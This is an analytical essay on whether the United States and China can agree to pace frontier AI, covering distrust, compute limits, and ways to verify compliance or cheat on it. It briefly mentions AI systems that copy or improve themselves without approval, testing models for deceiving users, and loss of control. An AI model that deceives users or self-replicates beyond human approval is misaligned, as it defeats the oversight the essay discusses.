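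On November 30 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and its alignment work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in its own research on more capable AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

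Beijing's mood didn't visibly change, and Chinese experts were still rejecting American calls for a slowdown in December, as Kanchwala reported.

Anthropic's delay could hardly have reassured Beijing, even though a delay that costs a company money is better evidence of good intentions than an essay. Chinese officials can't check it from outside the company, a company can't speak for its government, and Washington had tightened the chip rules two weeks earlier. A Chinese official who already believed that Anthropic wanted to contain China could reasonably have kept believing it.

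### Was distrust the obstacle?

One way to judge the effect of distrust is to ask whether a government would accept the same limit if it were sure the other side would keep it.

Trump probably wouldn't accept mutual restraint even if he trusted Xi more. After the Shenzhen summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". American rules would cost American companies that money whether or not China kept its word. His argument against opening up while ahead would also apply to a friendly rival. If he prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, more trust in Xi won't change his mind.

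The administration takes a similar position with its allies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned European governments that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States then declined to sign a mild declaration on AI that China signed. Vance also warned against working with authoritarian governments, so distrust of Beijing may have played some part in that decision, though most of his complaints were about Europe's rules.

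Trump calls Xi his friend. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump presumably trusts Xi more than he trusts the Chinese state. Yet their three summits in seven months have produced no limit on AI development.

Doubt about the danger can also weaken the case for restraint. At the Shenzhen summit Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A leader who thinks one very unlikely has little reason to make concessions to prevent it. The same applies in Beijing, where the head of state security left loss of control off his list of AI's main risks.

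Distrust has had its clearest effect on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the rule of November 16 curbed China's access to chips in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury therefore both leads the AI talks and tightens the controls that Beijing most resents.

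American politics helped determine the timing of the new curbs. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing calls a smear. The scandal had increased pressure on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip smuggling, and Bessent had publicly criticised his department. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing knew these divisions were driving the curbs, which gave it a reason to stay close to Trump. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi met Trump as planned.

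The two governments have talked despite their distrust, which has had more influence over what they discuss. They have chosen subjects on which neither has to rely on the other's word, such as criminals, accidents and the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither wanted to automate. Subjects that would require trust or inspections, such as the size of training runs and each country's use of AI in its own security services, don't appear in anything they have published.

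The Americans raised China's misuse of AI in Geneva, but none of the texts published since then mentions it. This omission is surprising, given how much American distrust comes from repression in China. It makes an agreement easier to reach, because Beijing doesn't have to change how it governs. But an American who distrusts Beijing because of its treatment of the Uyghurs will find nothing reassuring in the agreements.

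Distrust also gives officials a respectable argument for a policy they may favour for other reasons. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" on November 20 and said that America's best defence was for its labs to stay at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may believe this, but an administration that wanted to avoid regulating its AI companies would use the same argument.

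Beijing also has mixed reasons for resisting a slowdown. Chinese critics of the idea point to American chip controls, which do make it a worse deal for China. But even if Washington lifted the controls, Beijing would still want AI to revive its economy and would still want to close the American lead. It would probably use the new chips to catch up before it discussed slowing down.

### What continued anyway

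Unofficial contacts have been steadier than official ones. Tsinghua and Brookings kept up their talks through the two years in which the governments held no AI talks. In November 2026 American party figures, strategists and business people went to Beijing for a dialogue between the two countries' political parties, which has now met 15 times. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told them that he wanted to see more cooperation on AI and technology treated less as a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

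Scientists have sometimes agreed on far more than their governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Nobody at the meeting could make companies or governments obey it. The American labs that now use AI to build its successors could say that people still approve the work, but they are much closer to that line than they were in 2024.

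Researchers in the two countries also still write papers together. *Wired* found that about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. But distrust has limited what the governments will support. When they renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they restricted it to basic research and excluded sensitive technologies such as AI. A joint project on testing whether a model is deceiving its users would be useful to both countries, but its organisers would have to get funding and permission outside the agreement.

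## Can rivals keep to limits without trusting each other?

Rivals can keep to limits without trusting each other if each can see enough of what the other is doing to check that it is complying. This checking is called verification. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that serious talks need shared self-interest but no mutual trust. Self-interest might start the talks, but each government would still need to verify the other's compliance.

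### How good do the checks have to be?

A country has reason to hold back once its confidence in its rival's restraint passes its critical trust level, and inspections can raise its confidence that far even if they would miss some cheating. Suppose the United States fears Chinese domination enough to need 72% confidence that China is complying, and starts at 50%. Inspectors then look for cheating and find none. If they would catch cheating 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the probability that China is complying rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%, so the United States can hold back. If it had started at 20%, the inspectors would need to catch just over 90% of cheating.

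Inspections also make cheating less attractive. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out when a state will keep a deal that it could secretly break. In simplified form, it complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

- S is the most that the deal can offer the state.
- λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period. Success also reveals the cheating and ends the deal.
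- τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded.
- G is what the state gains from success.
- k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 5, λ is 10% and k is 0.5. If success is worth 20, a 22% chance of detection in each period is enough to deter cheating. If it is worth 50, the chance has to be 89%. If it is worth more than 55, no inspection is enough to deter cheating, because the programme might succeed before anyone noticed it. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should therefore demand much stricter checks than someone who expects a long commercial contest.

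Detection also has to come early. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a forbidden model after its makers have trained and copied it can report what happened but can't give advance warning.

Experts can estimate how much cheating a monitoring system would miss, but politicians decide how much they will tolerate. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three. Daley writes that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

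### Showing compliance without showing secrets

States rarely agree to inspections, even those that could prove compliance. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a tradeoff between transparency and security. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A deal must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

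After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and interview staff of the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. Iraq had no weapons left to hide, but it obstructed the inspectors to protect him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

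Governments have found it easier to limit what they can count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could see a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain, for one, refused inspections partly because they would have shown France how weak British defences were. Satellites later let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos, which made their first limits on strategic weapons possible in 1972.

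Mobile missiles were harder to monitor because they could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked because negotiators narrowed the access. Inspectors could watch one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership had also changed by then. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises Vaynman's 2026 book, which argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

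Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have proposed two tests of whether states can control a technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely a country uses it, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

| | Narrow use | Use throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
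| Military use easy to distinguish | Missiles in silos: the best prospects for a deal | Warships: rivals can check from a distance |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel plants: inspectors must look closely but learn little else | Biotechnology and hacking tools: inspectors must look closely and would learn too much |

AI in general belongs with biotechnology and hacking tools. The same model can be used to plan a delivery route or an invasion, and AI will soon be in every ministry and most companies. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on all AI would fail, but they expect a project to build superintelligence to pass both tests. It would need the very largest data centres, and no economy would depend on superintelligence yet because it wouldn't exist.

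They are right about size but too optimistic about separating frontier training from other work. As Daley notes, the data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve customers, spies and soldiers. An inspector who measured its training runs could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites its security services use. Governments could reduce this risk by moving military work to other buildings, as Katzke and Futerman suggest. The data centres used for the largest training runs would then resemble nuclear fuel plants, which states have let foreigners inspect for decades.

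### The methods and their weak points

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. To stop such cheating, verifiers would have to watch known data centres, follow new chips from the factory, and find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and conclude that finding hidden chips is the hardest of these tasks and has received less attention than watching known data centres.

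**Satellites and electricity.** Data centres need distinctive cooling equipment and a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's public catalogue of the biggest data centres covers only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies could surely do better, but even they would struggle to spot a few thousand chips inside an ordinary factory.

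**Chip tracking.** A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and follow each one to a registered data centre. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Smuggling adds to the number of untraced chips. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the US government investigated the Singaporean firm Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China until Nvidia intervened. China also makes its own chips, so tracking would require access to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis, though Chinese firms have bought more than a million.

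**Inspections of data centres.** An inspector who walks through a data centre sees rows of humming cabinets, and needs instruments to learn what the chips are doing. Researchers have proposed a procedure that would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares each large job that it runs.
2. A device on the network records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data going in and out. Nobody can read the data from the fingerprint.
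3. Inspectors later choose some of the declared jobs, and a small computer that both sides trust runs parts of them again. The results should match the fingerprints.
4. Power meters show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing that the site has done.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the second step, though its method can't reveal an undeclared data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider such devices promising but warn that a determined state could probably get round them until engineers solve several problems. For example, a cheater might design a program to look like the declared one when inspectors rerun it.

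Security features inside the chips could show even more, but each side would have to trust whoever made the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in one of its chips, which Nvidia denied. A Chinese official who suspects a backdoor is unlikely to trust the same company's chips to check whether each side is keeping to the limits.

**Embedded evaluators.** Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. They would see internal models, records and staff messages, as Leicht and Singer explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). The US nuclear regulator has similarly stationed inspectors full-time at power plants since 1978. Evaluators can notice things that a power meter can't detect, such as a team that has stopped reporting its results. But they can work only where a company admits them, and they would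 learn its most valuable secrets.

Beijing may be more open to outside audits than its rejection of pacing suggests. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked in a post whether Washington shouldn't first subject its own companies to third-party audits, according to the Center for American Progress. CCTV was attacking Anthropic, but on September 12 Amodei committed the company to something very similar. An American negotiator could accept the demand and ask for the same audits of Chinese companies.

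**Whistleblowers.** Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which would matter most to people in China.

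The more people know about a secret project, the more likely one of them is to report it. If 500 people work on a hidden project and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so a future secret project may need very few people. That would leave fewer engineers who could expose a government's cheating, just as using AI in policing leaves fewer analysts who could leak.

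Several imperfect ways of detecting cheating can work well together. If three independent methods each miss half of all cheating, only one case in eight gets past all three. But the methods aren't fully independent, because keeping a building secret can defeat several of them at once. A secret building has no evaluators, inspectors or power meters, and its chips aren't on any register, so only spies, satellites and whistleblowers are left to detect it.

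### What better algorithms do to a limit on compute

Most proposed agreements would limit how much compute a developer may use to train a model, because chips are easier to monitor than research ideas. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, which weakens such limits.

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need almost ten months for a run of that size if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same site could produce an equally capable model in about a month, or a site with some 1,100 chips could do it in ten months.

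Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but a lower limit applies to more companies and universities, and hidden sites become too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspections of known data centres and tracking of new chips to keep working fairly well, but they expect the search for hidden chips to become impossible. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient training would weaken their case for a treaty. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without new training if it gets more computing time to reason about each question.

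Scher's answer is to restrict some AI research as well, which would be far harder to police. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, which would fit in a cupboard. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on bigger, more visible systems. Scher also thinks that probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough to interview.

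Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Monitoring tens of thousands of scientists' computers would also give both governments a new way to surveil their own citizens. In China the police would run the monitoring, and an agreement that people want partly because they fear AI-powered repression would lead to more of that repression.

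So a limit on compute is more useful as a way to gain time than as a permanent settlement. If it holds for three or four years, it gives researchers time to make AI safer and inspectors time to develop better instruments.

### Three ways to get Beijing to agree

#### Build a lead and bargain from strength

The Institute for Progress, whose staff wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), wants the United States to extend its lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. It also supports funding verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties". Seeking an advantage doesn't rule out an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued both advantage and stability when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

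The best objection is that this approach offers China very little. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) points out that China has overtaken the United States in AI patents and the rollout of robots, and a country that thinks it is catching up has little reason to stop. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls, but many who favour keeping the American lead would refuse. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 against exchanging chips for Chinese promises on safety. Beijing could indeed break a promise after the chips had arrived, but the lead is of little use in a negotiation if Washington won't trade any of it.

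According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, nuclear talks with Moscow achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and two agreements followed within a year. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union both before and after the crisis, so fear probably did more than American strength to bring about these first agreements. The Council notes that China's leaders have had no comparable scare with AI.

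#### Reassure Beijing about its rule

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, want Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to undermine the Party's authority. They think China will eventually get very powerful AI whatever the United States does, because it has the engineers, and chip controls can only slow it down. If the Party believed that American AI threatened its survival, it might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or build an enormous data centre faster than the United States could. Reassurance would make it easier for Chinese leaders to be careful, and Beijing would need less trust before holding back.

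Nobody can check a promise of this kind. Trump may mean it, but the next president may not, and Beijing tends to blame foreigners for protests even when foreigners had no part in them. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington also take steps that help everyone, such as fixing security flaws in open-source software used worldwide. Such fixes would be more convincing than a speech, because an American agency that planned to attack Chinese networks would want those flaws left unfixed.

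#### Threaten to throttle China's AI

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) start from the view that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about mutual pacing. The obvious targets are chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing time. The threat would work like the trust dilemma in reverse, because mutual restraint looks better to China if it expects racing to go badly.

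China has shown that it can retaliate. When it restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, it controlled roughly 70% of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. GZERO Media reports that Chinese retaliation made Trump back down in that year's trade war. McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China depends on foreign trade, but also estimates that a full break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Beijing knows this and may bet that Washington won't carry out its threat. Washington also has less left to threaten, because it has already restricted most of what it could and did not ask for pacing in return.

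Salib and Goldstein are right that Beijing will want to know where a deal leaves it in the end, which the other two approaches largely ignore. Their threat would work better with a matching offer. Baker and colleagues mention that good checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace sweeping bans. Washington could then sell chips to Chinese data centres that accept monitoring, and stop if the monitoring stopped. That would answer part of the Carnegie Endowment's objection, because Beijing would have to keep complying to get the next delivery. It would be hard to win support for this in Washington, where GZERO Media expects Congress to tighten the controls further.

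### Which promises can a rival check?

| Promise | Could a rival check it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every training run above a set size | Partly now, and better once monitoring devices are ready | Hidden sites, and runs split between several sites |
| Stay below a limit on compute | As above | Better algorithms make the limit obsolete |
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Yes, by testing the released model again | Models that a company uses only in-house |
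| Stop some kinds of research | Only with very intrusive monitoring | Experiments that need only a few chips |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Hardly | Software can remove the human in minutes |
| Not use AI to undermine the other's government | No | Secret operations leave few traces |
| Not use AI to repress one's own citizens | No | Police use looks like ordinary use |

Declaring large training runs is the most promising place to start. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, because both countries could keep building, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise. Declarations might even suit Trump, since neither country would have to give up its place in the race. However, a government that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would want to keep its largest run secret.

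Testing before release would be easier still. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes that a neutral body set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and that auditors certify each model against them. American websites could host a Chinese open-weight model only if it passed. This needs very little trust, because each side could repeat the other's tests on any open model. But testing before release wouldn't slow a company that kept its strongest model in-house, where AI that helps build better AI would mostly be used.

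The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November is near the bottom of the table. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which an officer approves every strike, but the army could change the settings the next day.

### Can an agreement cover repression at home?

A promise not to use AI against one's own people would be even harder to check than one about weapons. About 6,000 chips could screen every message sent in China, and satellites can reliably find a site only if it has about 10,000. The chips could sit in an ordinary commercial data centre, where a model flagging dissent would do much the same work as one flagging fraud. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read the police's instructions to the model and probably some of the messages.

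Beijing would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors examine how it polices its citizens, which it considers an internal matter. Its security services would fear inspectors, as Saddam Hussein's did, because anyone who learned how the Party finds its opponents could help those opponents hide. Washington wouldn't welcome Chinese inspectors at its immigration agency either.

So any realistic agreement would leave repression out. People who want the United States to stay ahead mainly because of China's treatment of the Uyghurs may wonder why they should support such an agreement.

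During the Cold War, the United States signed arms control treaties with a Soviet government that sent dissidents to labour camps and psychiatric hospitals. The treaties didn't free anyone, but they made nuclear war less likely, which was good for dissidents too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits the treaties with making each side more predictable to the other.

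Tying a deal to human rights could also backfire. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, and far fewer Jews were able to leave that year than in 1973, although the number had begun to fall earlier. The Helsinki accords of 1975, which were separate from the nuclear treaties, did more good. They included an unenforceable Soviet promise to respect human rights, and Soviet citizens formed groups to report violations. The police jailed many members, but their reports reached other countries.

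The Cold War also gives reasons to refuse a deal, because a government that has invested in an agreement may stop criticising its partner. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a hawkish defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. If Washington was slow to enforce its own treaties, it would be even slower to raise the treatment of the Uyghurs, which no AI treaty would mention. Brundage and Werner even say that America's waning interest in a liberal world order, including human rights, could make a deal easier.

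The case against a deal is also stronger for AI than for missiles because a government can use AI to repress its own citizens. The Soviet police had no use for an intermediate-range missile, so a treaty limiting those missiles didn't help them. An agreement on AI could leave China with everything it needs to watch its citizens, and the Party would face less foreign pressure while it did so. If AI makes the Party much harder to remove, the people it represses may have to wait far longer for the sort of change that came to Moscow in the late 1980s.

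The case for a deal still seems stronger to anyone who thinks a race could end in war or in AI that nobody controls, because refusing to sign would not help people in China. Chinese police already have the models and chips to read everyone's messages, and would keep them with or without a deal. A limit on frontier models might even slightly delay more capable police tools.

But the answer depends on what Washington offers in return for Chinese restraint. If it offers chips, it eases the one shortage that may limit how many people the Chinese police can investigate closely. Monitors could confirm that a Chinese data centre wasn't training a forbidden model, but they couldn't easily tell whether its AI agents were building cases against dissidents. Washington could avoid this by offering something else, such as lower tariffs, though Beijing has complained most about chips.
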